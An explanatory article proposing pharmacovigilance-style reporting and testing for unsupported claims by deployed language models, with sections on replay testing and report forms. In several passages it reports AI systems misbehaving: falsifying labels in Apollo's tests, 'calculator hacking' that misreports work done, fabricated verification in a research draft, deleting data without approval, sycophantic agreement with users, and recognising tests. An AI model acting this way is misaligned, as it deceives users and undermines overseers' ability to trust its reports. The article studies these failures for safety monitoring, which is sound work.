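# Monitoring released AI models for unsupported claims with the methods of drug safety reporting

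## How drug safety monitoring works and how it would apply to AI models

Drug safety monitoring, or pharmacovigilance, is the work of detecting, assessing and preventing harm from medicines already on sale. Clinical trials are too small and too short to reveal every harm a drug can cause, so regulators collect reports of suspected reactions from patients, doctors and manufacturers. They search the reports for unusual patterns, judge whether the drug caused the reactions, and change its label or withdraw it if necessary. Since 2021, researchers have proposed monitoring AI systems in much the same way.

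Such monitoring could track unsupported claims, which are statements that an AI model presents as fact, or as an account of its own work, without support in its sources, in its context (the text in front of it) or in the record of what it did. Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, still make such claims. Systems for catching problems with drugs after release are decades old, but most of the equivalents for AI models exist only as proposals.

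### One wrong answer, followed through the system

*Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher at the company. The chatbot confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. Suppose a student puts one of those titles in a bibliography, and a librarian tells the student that Kalai wrote no such dissertation. If the chatbot were a drug and the wrong title a rash, the case would pass through five stages of drug safety monitoring.

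It would enter as a spontaneous report, which is an account sent in by someone who noticed a suspected failure, rather than data from a planned study. Patients, carers, health workers and manufacturers can all report a drug reaction, and in the United States they can do so through MedWatch, a programme of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Their reports go into a reporting system, meaning the organisation, forms and database used to collect and analyse them. The student has no comparable system to report to. A thumbs-down button sends feedback to the developer, and *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that the public databases of AI incidents mostly collect events that made the news.

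Someone then has to code the report by translating its free text into standard terms, so that a computer can group it with similar cases. A patient's "my heart was pounding" becomes "Palpitations" in the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). The 55,177 FDA cases used in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) contained 9,168 distinct reaction terms and 4,668 drugs. AI has no such dictionary. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, hosts several classification schemes, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that nobody has applied any one of them to the whole collection. The student's case is also hard to code, because a wrong title is a confident falsehood when it answers a factual question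 but an invented source when it is offered as a reference in an essay. Without a written rule, two coders could put the same failure in different categories, separating reports that should be counted together.

The next stage is signal detection, in which analysts look for pairings of product and event that are reported more often than expected. A signal is a pattern in the evidence that suggests a new or changed problem and justifies investigation, but doesn't prove the problem exists. One wrong dissertation title would hardly count as a signal. An analyst would have reason to investigate if wrong titles made up a tenth of all reports about one model version but a hundredth of reports about other versions. Analysts usually make such comparisons with disproportionality analysis, which compares how often a type of failure appears in reports about one product with how often it appears in reports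 about others.

A signal does not show what caused the failures. Causality assessment is a judgement of how likely it is that the suspected product caused the reported event. Drug reviewers often use the Naranjo scale, ten scored questions on matters such as timing, other possible causes and whether the reaction came back when the patient took the drug again. The work is slow because a single report can involve many drugs and events. The 215 reports that Lopez and her co-authors gave to human experts contained 1,562 drug-event pairs, about seven per report. The failure in the student's report could also have causes other than the model. A search tool might have fetched the wrong page, or the app built around the model might have given it bad instructions. The quickest check is to ask the same version the same question again, which is roughly what the OpenAI staff did when they collected three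 wrong titles instead of one.

The last step is to act on the problem. A regulator can add a warning to a drug's label, restrict its use or take it off the market. For a chatbot, Dai and her co-authors describe a speculative scheme in which OpenAI gathers transcripts and notes from users, looks for dangerous behaviour on a wide scale, and responds by returning to the previous model version and investigating why its own tests missed the problem. A wrong dissertation title would hardly justify returning to an earlier version. More suitable remedies would be further training, so that the model answers "I don't know" when it lacks the information, or a notice that its bibliographic answers need checking. Monitoring then has to resume to find out whether the remedy helped. *From Theory to Practice* (2025), a collection of case studies on language models at work, ends its outline of the drug safety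 cycle with communication and renewed monitoring.

### What counts as an honesty failure

An honesty failure is an unsupported claim that a model presents as reliable, whether or not anyone can show that the model had information to the contrary. Most cases fall into four types.

An invented source is a reference, quotation or legal case that does not exist. *Safety Monitoring of High-Risk Antibiotics Using Artificial Intelligence*, a medical review, lists invented references among the documented failures of language models, along with made-up drug interactions. A confident falsehood is a false statement of fact made without any sign of doubt. For example, OpenAI staff asked a model for Kalai's birthday and got three wrong dates. A false account of work done is about the model's own actions, as when a coding assistant reports that it ran the tests and they all passed, but the log contains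 no test run. The fourth type is agreement with a user's false belief. After an update in April 2025, for example, ChatGPT endorsed users' flat-earth and conspiracy theories.

These categories only partly overlap with "hallucinations", which OpenAI defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". That definition depends on whether a statement is false, while these categories depend on whether it is supported. A model that faithfully summarises a mistaken document makes a false but supported claim, because the error came from the document. A model that guesses a birthday has one chance in 365 of being right, and even a correct guess is unsupported. Checking the answer against a reference work would miss a correct guess, but asking the question several more times would probably catch it, because a guess tends to change from one run to the next.

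Hedging matters as well. "I have not checked this, but I think it was 2001" is a weak answer and an honest one.

Most official definitions of an AI incident require harm, so they exclude honesty failures that hurt no one. The definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The European Union's AI Act has a similar threshold for a "serious incident". A faulty bibliography meets neither definition. Drug safety reporting, by contrast, includes mild reactions such as headaches as well as severe ones such as liver failure, partly because a pattern of mild complaints can be the first sign of a more serious problem.

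### Counting without settling intent

Reviewers can count unsupported claims without settling the contested question of whether a language model can intend to deceive. They compare what the model wrote with what the source, the conversation or the log contains, all of which anyone can inspect. Similarly, in drug safety reporting, a nurse can report a rash without proving that the tablet caused it.

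Many unsupported claims also have a good explanation that doesn't involve motive. OpenAI traces them to training and scoring. In its first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word from huge amounts of text, with no labels marking which statements are true. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows regular patterns, but it can't predict a stranger's birthday, which follows no pattern. Later, most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains. Two OpenAI models show this effect on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. A score based only on right answers would rate the two about equally, although o4-mini gave nearly three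 times as many wrong answers. These error rates can be measured with an answer key, without a theory of either model's motives.

Definitions that include deception are harder to apply, because someone has to decide that a technique was deceptive before the event becomes reportable. For example, SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report certain "critical safety incidents". One kind is a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrably increases catastrophic risk.

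Setting intent aside has drawbacks. A model that misled people deliberately might do so mainly where it expected no one to check, in which case a low count would be weak evidence of honesty. Intent may also affect which remedy works, because a fix for guessing may do nothing about concealment. Monitors can still start counting before anyone has answered these questions, and the counts may help them decide where to look.

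### How drug monitoring came about

In 1937 the American company S. E. Massengill sold the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No law had required the company to test the mixture for safety, and in 1938 Congress passed a law requiring evidence of safety before sale.

Thalidomide exposed a different gap, the lack of any organisation responsible for putting together doctors' observations of harm. The drug went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It harmed around 10,000 babies, many of whom had shortened or missing limbs, before the manufacturer withdrew it there in late 1961. Individual doctors, among them Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney, raised the alarm after repeatedly seeing a rare defect. In 1962 the Kefauver-Harris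 Amendments to US drug law required manufacturers to prove that a drug works before selling it and to report adverse effects to the FDA afterwards. Britain started its Yellow Card reporting scheme in 1964, and the World Health Organization (WHO) began pooling reports from several countries in 1968.

*Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* gives the standard distinction in drug safety between adverse events and adverse reactions. An adverse event is any unwelcome medical occurrence that follows the use of a medicine, whatever its cause. An adverse reaction is a harmful, unintended response that the medicine is at least reasonably suspected of causing. For example, a patient who takes a tablet and then breaks a leg has had an adverse event. If the tablet makes people dizzy, the fracture may be part of an adverse reaction.

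The accepted definition of a signal comes from a working group of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) and dates from 2010. It defines a signal as information from one or more sources that suggests a new, possibly causal link between a product and an event, or a new aspect of a known link. Reviewers must also judge the link likely enough to justify checking. The definition doesn't require a particular number of reports, so a few striking cases can qualify. Even a thousand reports of a side effect already on the label may not be a signal if they add nothing new.

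Four databases appear often in the literature on drug safety monitoring. VigiBase is the WHO's global collection of reports. The FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) received more than two million reports on drugs and biological products in 2025, nearly three times the number in 2011. A draft report by CIOMS (2025) charts the growth of both databases. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention run jointly, has collected reports on vaccines in the United States since 1990. The Yellow Card scheme serves the United Kingdom.

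On March 11, 2026, the FDA replaced FAERS with the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), moved the FAERS data into it, and began publishing reports daily instead of quarterly. Research on older data still uses the name FAERS. The agency had been handling about six million reports a year, on everything from drugs to animal food, in seven separate databases. It is less clear whether AEMS has also replaced VAERS, the vaccine system. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* treats the launch as the end of VAERS. The FDA's notice lists VAERS among the systems that AEMS replaces, with a note that AEMS will display VAERS data. But Fiscus points out in *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* that the VAERS website, infrastructure and reporting requirements have not changed.

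Visitors to the new dashboard must first acknowledge a warning that its data alone cannot show how often an event occurs or whether one product is worse than another. Reports of harm do not include a reliable count of the people who took the drug without being harmed.

### From drug to model version

Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, set drug safety practices beside possible counterparts for AI systems in hospitals. Extended to unsupported claims, the pairing looks like this:

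| Drug safety | Monitoring an AI model for honesty failures |
|---|---|
| Drug product | Model version: one exact release with its settings |
| Adverse event | An unsupported claim in the output, cause still open |
| Adverse reaction | An unsupported claim that reviewers suspect the model version itself produced |
| Exposure: people treated, or doses | Exposure: responses in which the failure could have occurred |
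| MedDRA terms | Types of unsupported claim, with no agreed dictionary yet |
| Rechallenge: giving the drug again | Re-running the same input on the same version |
| Dechallenge: stopping the drug | Running the same input without the suspected version or tool |
| Label change or withdrawal | Warning to users, retraining, or return to an earlier version |

The parallel is good enough to work with, and it breaks in four places.

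A company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight without changing the chatbot's name, whereas a tablet sold under one name keeps the same active ingredient from month to month. A report that mentions only "ChatGPT" therefore doesn't identify the model involved. In medicine, by contrast, Balendran and colleagues note that regulators have mostly approved "locked" AI systems, which cannot change after approval.

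A drug also has a short list of approved uses and doses, while one model writes code, summarises contracts and answers questions about dissertations. An overall failure rate for the model therefore averages over tasks that have little in common. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for a more specific question: among a stated group, exposed in a stated way, how many countable failures occur in a stated period? For the student's problem, the question might be how many of one model version's responses to requests for academic references name a work that does not exist, per month. Outsiders seldom know the number of such requests, which is the exposure. They also do not know what share of real failures goes unreported. A rise in complaints may therefore mean that the model got worse, that people used it more,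 or that users became readier to complain.

A drug reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 may depend on that patient's genes, age or other medicines, but all copies of a model version share the same faults. If one copy invents a reference, the others have the same tendency, and anyone who sends the same input has roughly the same chance of receiving an invented reference. One well-documented case can therefore reveal a fault that affects every user, which a single report of a drug reaction seldom does. Shared faults also make failures harder to count. If 5,000 people receive the same invented reference, that could count as one failure or 5,000, and Sidhu and colleagues list this question among the field's open problems. Counting it as one is probably better for finding the fault, and counting it as 5,000 is better for judging how much damage it did.

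The last difference mostly favours AI. A rash fades, so the reviewer has to rely on what the patient remembers and the doctor wrote down. An unsupported claim is text, so a stored copy of the exchange preserves the claim itself and much of what led to it. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) proposes recording every use of a medical AI model, with its inputs, outputs and outcomes. It describes a deployment in New York where monitoring of 2,914,264 records revealed that performance fell during severe weather, which testing before release had not shown. Such records also permit active surveillance, which means checking a planned sample of real use without waiting for reports. A reviewer can also re-run the input dozens of times, whereas giving a patient a suspect drug even once more may be dangerous.

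Re-running has limits. Models choose their words partly at random, so the result is a frequency and rarely a yes or no. The old version of the model may no longer be available, or a web page the model consulted may have changed. Conversations also contain private information, and Balendran and colleagues expect privacy to be a bigger obstacle for hospital AI than for drug studies, which can use data without names.

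### Algorithmovigilance and the proposals after it

In 2021, the physician and informatics researcher Peter Embí gave the name algorithmovigilance to the use of drug safety monitoring methods for algorithms. Regenstrief Institute's *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021) reports his definition: the scientific methods and activities for evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of algorithms in health care. Embí was commenting on a study of algorithms that predict postpartum depression, and his concern was bias, not invented references. He also warned that algorithms vary in ways drugs do not, depending on who uses them and in what setting. By 2024 he had moved to Vanderbilt University Medical Center. His *Enabling Effectiveness, Safety, and Equity via Algorithmovigilance* (2024) presents a monitoring system there that combines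 dashboards with teams who capture adverse events and respond to them. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* calls the term established and extends it to complaints and user behaviour as well as technical performance.

Balendran and colleagues propose five practices borrowed from drug safety monitoring. Hospitals would keep evaluating an AI system after approval, using data from other places and later dates. Anyone in contact with the system could file a case report. Institutions would describe data and models in a common vocabulary. To find the cause of an error, investigators would reproduce it and then test how each component contributed. A document for users would list known failures and their frequencies, like the leaflet in a box of tablets. The paper does not test these practices, but Balendran and colleagues think they would also work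 outside medicine.

The proposals of 2025 moved from hospitals to AI in general. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) presented a statistical test that runs as reports arrive. On real vaccine reports, it identified groups already known to have more side effects. Dai, Raji and colleagues then extended the idea to any AI system whose users can report problems, and said they knew of no such scheme in mainstream use. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argued for a government-backed system in which only the most serious events must be reported. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examined how to design the institutions that would run such a system in the United States.

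In 2026 researchers turned to interpreting the reports. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted types of incident into phases like those of an epidemic in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They concluded that statistical models could help experts assign the phases but not replace a panel of them. Mengesha and colleagues separated growth in use from growth in harm per use. Sidhu and colleagues drafted monitoring guidelines and a reporting template.

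As of May 2026, only the European Union and California required reports of AI incidents, with New York to follow in 2027, and all three limit the requirement to severe events, according to Mengesha and colleagues. In Congress, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office. An invented dissertation would presumably not be covered. *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology run a voluntary programme and a national database for AI "vulnerabilities, failures, and other flaws", according to a summary by House Science Committee Republicans. That phrase is broad enough to include honesty failures if the institute chose to read it that way. In mid-September,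 Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

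## What testing before release misses

Drug companies usually test a new medicine on a few thousand people before they sell it to millions. For drugs taken long-term for conditions that are not life-threatening, the international guideline ICH E1 recommends testing on about 1,500 people, of whom only 100 need to take the drug for a full year. A reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 has an 86% chance of not occurring among 1,500. Trials also leave out many of the people who later take the drug, such as pregnant women and frail patients on several other medicines. Some harms take longer to appear than most trials last. The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) went on sale in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a three-year trial showed extra heart attacks and strokes, mostly after 18 months of use.

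Tests of AI models have similar weaknesses. A developer checks a limited number of responses before release, and users then receive many millions. The developer's staff choose the prompts, so the tests leave out users and tasks they didn't anticipate. Many tests score a single answer, but some failures build up over a long conversation. The developer can also change the model after testing it. In addition, the model can sometimes detect that it is being tested.

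### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a developer runs *n* tests and finds no unsupported claims. The true failure rate, *p*, may still be above zero. If the tests are independent of one another, the probability that all of them come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, statisticians usually ask which *p* would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

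(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model completes *n* tests without a failure, the results rule out failure rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 such tests, the model could still fail about three times in 10,000. At 100 million responses a day, that would be 30,000 failures a day. The real number may be far smaller, or zero, but lowering the limit to 30 a day would take 10 million tests without a failure.

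The calculation assumes that the grader recognises every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and even a small difference between the two can greatly change the failure rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports that model's safety tests, includes an experiment by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task that involved labelling data. In 20,000 runs with prompts that explained the harm wrong labels would do, Astra falsified none, so the rule of three puts its failure rate below 1.5 in 10,000. In 10,000 runs without the explanation, Astra falsified labels 17 times, more than ten times that limit. Apollo ran the older GPT-5.6 Sol only 100 times, which was enough to detect the problem because Sol falsified labels in 36 runs.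 At Astra's rate of 17 in 10,000, 100 runs would have shown no falsified labels about 84% of the time.

### Where tests differ from real use

Developers often test with prompts that earlier models handled badly. These prompts are useful for comparing models under stress but can be poor predictors of ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared the results of such tests at OpenAI with how its models behaved after release. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all had a failure rate of zero on the extremism prompts. In real conversations, their rates of disallowed extremist content were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 responses, respectively. OpenAI was not yet tracking another failure, which it calls "calculator hacking". GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had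 run a search, which gave a false account of the work it had done.

Long conversations are harder to test because the user's next message depends on the model's last answer, so OpenAI uses simulated users who respond to the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for the August update to ChatGPT, reports that the share of acceptable responses in simulated conversations about self-harm fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in trials with real users, and it said it would investigate the disparity. Simulated conversations may be as unrepresentative of real use as hand-written prompts are.

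Companies that build products on a model add their own instructions, documents and search tools, and the developer can't test combinations it has never seen. In one test, OpenAI gave models a task that needed a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often they failed to admit this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit it ten times as often as Astra. But OpenAI ran the test without the standing instructions its own products use to discourage deception. Another company's product may have different instructions, or a search tool that returns an outdated page instead of failing.

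Instructions can also make a model less honest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports cases of cheating and fabricated research results, and says these problems can be worse when the instructions stress persistence. In one case, during the company's own use, GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to present an equation as computed and verified, although the calculation had never produced that result.

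Even a good test can be out of date within weeks. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, then used for everyday chats in ChatGPT, in May and June 2026, and replaced it in August. After the August release, two different models were in use under the name GPT-5.6 Sol, because users of the coding tool Codex stayed on the July version. Williams and colleagues also found that the rate of a given failure often varied more within one release than between that release and the next. They caution that the variation may not come from the models themselves, because OpenAI was also editing the models' standing instructions during those periods.

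The last gap, that models may recognise when they are being tested, has no close parallel in drug trials. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each conventional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. In Apollo's experiments, Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

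*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a comparison OpenAI published in November, found that all six models it studied did worse in tests than in comparable real work. It examined how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent what the test measured changed its results, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions, but telling it that it was in a test made no significant difference. A developer therefore can't correct a test score by assuming that real behaviour will be somewhat worse, because the score can be too low as well as too high.

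### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's post-mortem *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's review.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score that training pushes a model to increase. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

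Before release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests used for release decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions by measures such as ratings and patterns of use. Those users seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy.

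OpenAI had to weigh good test results against a vague unease about the update. It released the update, mainly because the test users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Complaints soon spread on social media. Dai and colleagues describe posts in which ChatGPT encouraged people to stop taking their medication. Some users also invented provocative prompts to show how far the model would go, much as professional testers do. Unlike many faults, this one was easy to demonstrate in a funny or shocking post. OpenAI monitored user feedback and its own data over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday, April 28, it began returning all users to the previous version, which took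 about 24 hours.

Testing more responses would probably not have prevented this. The rule of three deals with failures too rare to appear in a sample, but this one was common enough for users to notice within days. The problem was that OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then judged it partly by the same measure, so a larger A/B test might only have made the company more confident in the wrong answer. OpenAI's first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also says that the company had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

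Before the rollback, OpenAI had been extending its tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block releases. Afterward, it promised to treat hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback.

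### Replaying old conversations through a new model

Since then, developers have made their tests more like real use. OpenAI now tests models on conversations in which users reported factual errors. On those conversations, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol had a factual error rate roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's. It improved by about as much on fact-heavy prompts and on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. These results are good evidence of progress on known weaknesses. They reveal less about errors that users didn't notice, and OpenAI warns that the results do not show how often errors occur in ordinary use.

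Replay, a more ambitious method, tests a new model on past conversations. Williams and colleagues took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then wrote the next response. An automated audit searched these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders counted the known kinds. The resulting rates served as forecasts of how often the new model would misbehave after release. Once it was released, the same graders examined real conversations to check the forecasts. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

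Replay was much better than the older tests at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Among types of disallowed content whose real rate changed by at least half, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. An automated audit of replayed conversations would also have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. That result is encouraging, but it involves only one failure, which was fairly common and already known to the researchers.

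The most recent published comparison of numerical forecasts with behaviour after release appears to be the one for GPT-5.4, and its results are mixed. Williams and colleagues compared replay with the simplest forecast, which is that every rate stays the same as for the previous model. Replay was more accurate for 11 of 20 types of misbehaviour, but not on average across all of them. Where rates had changed substantially, it was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, an honesty failure. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated setting and the real one.

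The team registered its first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, it improved the simulation and registered a second, final set on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made the final forecasts without knowing the outcomes, but too late to inform the decision to release the model. The March forecasts did not beat the assumption of no change either.

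Evidence from later models is inconclusive so far. OpenAI changed its simulation so much after GPT-5.5 that it could not fairly check its forecasts for that model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted about 10% less concealed uncertainty and about 30% less misrepresentation of completed work than for GPT-5.5. It also predicted an increase in serious overreach during coding, such as deleting data without approval, and found an increase of similar size when its own staff used the model.

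### What replay cannot show

The main study left out conversations with attached files, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, and products that other companies build with OpenAI's API. It also excluded users who do not let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. The forecast would therefore miss an invented quotation from an uploaded contract, or a false answer caused by the search tool in another company's product.

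Replay also stops after one response, so it can't show how a user would react to the new model or where the conversation would go next. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments, but their estimates didn't meaningfully improve. That may be true for most of their categories but not for sycophancy, which can grow as a user and a model encourage each other. Replay would probably still have exposed the flattery in the April 2025 update, since it was visible in single responses, provided that the audit had found it or someone had told the grader to count it.

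Grader errors also make testing less reliable. For GPT-5.6 Sol, replay suggested an increase in fabricated facts, but OpenAI discounted this result, partly because its grader for that category raises more false alarms than others. Graders of dishonest behaviour rely heavily on the model's written reasoning, so they could miss more if future models stop writing down important steps.

Testing can miss rare failures at any realistic sample size. A replay of one million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real responses after GPT-5.4's release, but could rule out only new types of misbehaviour that occurred more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 responses. At 100 million responses a day, a new type of failure could still occur up to about 2,900 times a day. The rule of three would give a stricter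 limit of about 0.4 per 100,000, but it assumes that one case is enough for detection, whereas the researchers assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new problem only after ten cases.

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because a coding agent may change files or call services that no longer exist in the same state. OpenAI uses another model to imitate the tools' responses. A judge model asked to pick the real transcript from a pair chose Astra's replayed one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Yet Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI gives more weight to the judge's result, because several models had produced the original traffic. After OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed such awareness, serious failures in replay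 were still 57% less common for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Replay did better in ordinary chats, where the rate of signs of test awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

Outsiders can run a weaker version of this test with public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024, through each of three models. Their forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The forecasts were right about which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

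Finally, old conversations contain only the tasks people gave earlier models. If a new model can do new kinds of work, people will give it tasks that are not in the sample, and nobody can correct the forecast for those tasks in advance.

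## Who collects reports and what each must contain

Users are the first to see how a new model handles tasks that no earlier model was given. Analysts can use their reports only if the reports contain enough detail to check, and drug regulators have a minimum standard for this. A valid report of a side effect has four elements: an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, at least one suspected drug and at least one suspected reaction. The patient can stay anonymous, because initials or an age and sex are enough to show that the reaction happened to a particular person. A pharmacist's remark that "a few customers got a rash" is not a valid report, because nobody can follow up on those customers or tell whether another report describes one of them. A drug company that receives an incomplete report must try to get the missing elements.

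### From a drug report to a model report

Most of these elements have a direct equivalent, with the model version replacing the drug and the unsupported claim replacing the reaction. The patient's equivalent is less obvious. It is the particular conversation, which links the model version to the claim as the patient links the drug to the reaction. The person affected may not be the one who files the report. Dai and colleagues would also accept reports from users' friends and relatives, such as someone whose partner has been hearing from a chatbot for two weeks that they are a "chosen one".

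A real error helps to show what else a report would need. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the announcement of a new default model for ChatGPT, compares how two models answered a user who asked whether some algebra looked okay. The user was solving √(x + 7) = x − 1 and had moved a term incorrectly. The older model, GPT-5.3 Instant, called the work "clean and correct", then noticed that the user's answer of 3 did not fit the equation, and concluded that there was "no real solution". In fact there is one. If the user had reported the mistake, the form might have looked like this:

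| Field | Counterpart in a drug report | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Doctor, patient or manufacturer | The user who asked the question |
| Conversation | Patient | One ChatGPT conversation, identifier unknown |
| Model version and date | Drug and batch number | GPT-5.3 Instant, on or before May 5, 2026 |
| Settings and tools | Dose and other medicines | Unknown |
| Claim, with transcript | Suspected reaction | √(x + 7) = x − 1 has "no real solution"; full answer attached |
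| Evidence that the claim is unsupported | Examination and test results | x = (3 + √33)/2, about 4.37, makes both sides equal to about 3.37 |
| Consequence | Outcome for the patient | None known |

The version field can be hard to fill in because users may not know which model answered them. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.5 Instant on May 5 but let paying users keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months, so the date of a conversation doesn't show which model was used. Programmers access the newer model as "chat-latest", a name that doesn't identify a particular release. The simplest remedy would be a report button that fills in the exact version automatically.

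Settings matter because they can change what counts as support for a claim. GPT-5.5 Instant can draw on a user's past chats, files and Gmail, and the free version uses fewer past chats than the paid ones. ChatGPT lists the "memory sources" behind a personalised answer, but OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete, and shared copies of the chat omit it. An outside analyst with only the shared copy might think the model made up a fact that came from an old email. They might also re-run the question, get a different answer, and wrongly conclude that the reporter had made a mistake.

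The evidence a report needs depends on the type of failure. A calculation is enough to show an algebra error, and a log can show whether a coding assistant ran its tests. Nobody can directly prove that a book doesn't exist, so for an invented source the reporter can only list the catalogues they searched. When a model has agreed with a user's false belief, the report must also include the user's message, because the failure is the model's agreement with it.

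If this form required a minimum set of information, as drug reports do, the model version and the transcript would be the best choices. An investigator can often work out later why a claim was wrong and what damage it did, but can't recover a deleted conversation.

### Coding a sentence

MedDRA, the dictionary of drug reactions, arranges its terms in five levels. "Feeling queasy" is one of more than 80,000 terms at the bottom. It belongs to "Nausea", which belongs to "Gastrointestinal disorders", one of 27 broad classes at the top. An analyst can therefore search for nausea alone or for stomach and bowel problems in general.

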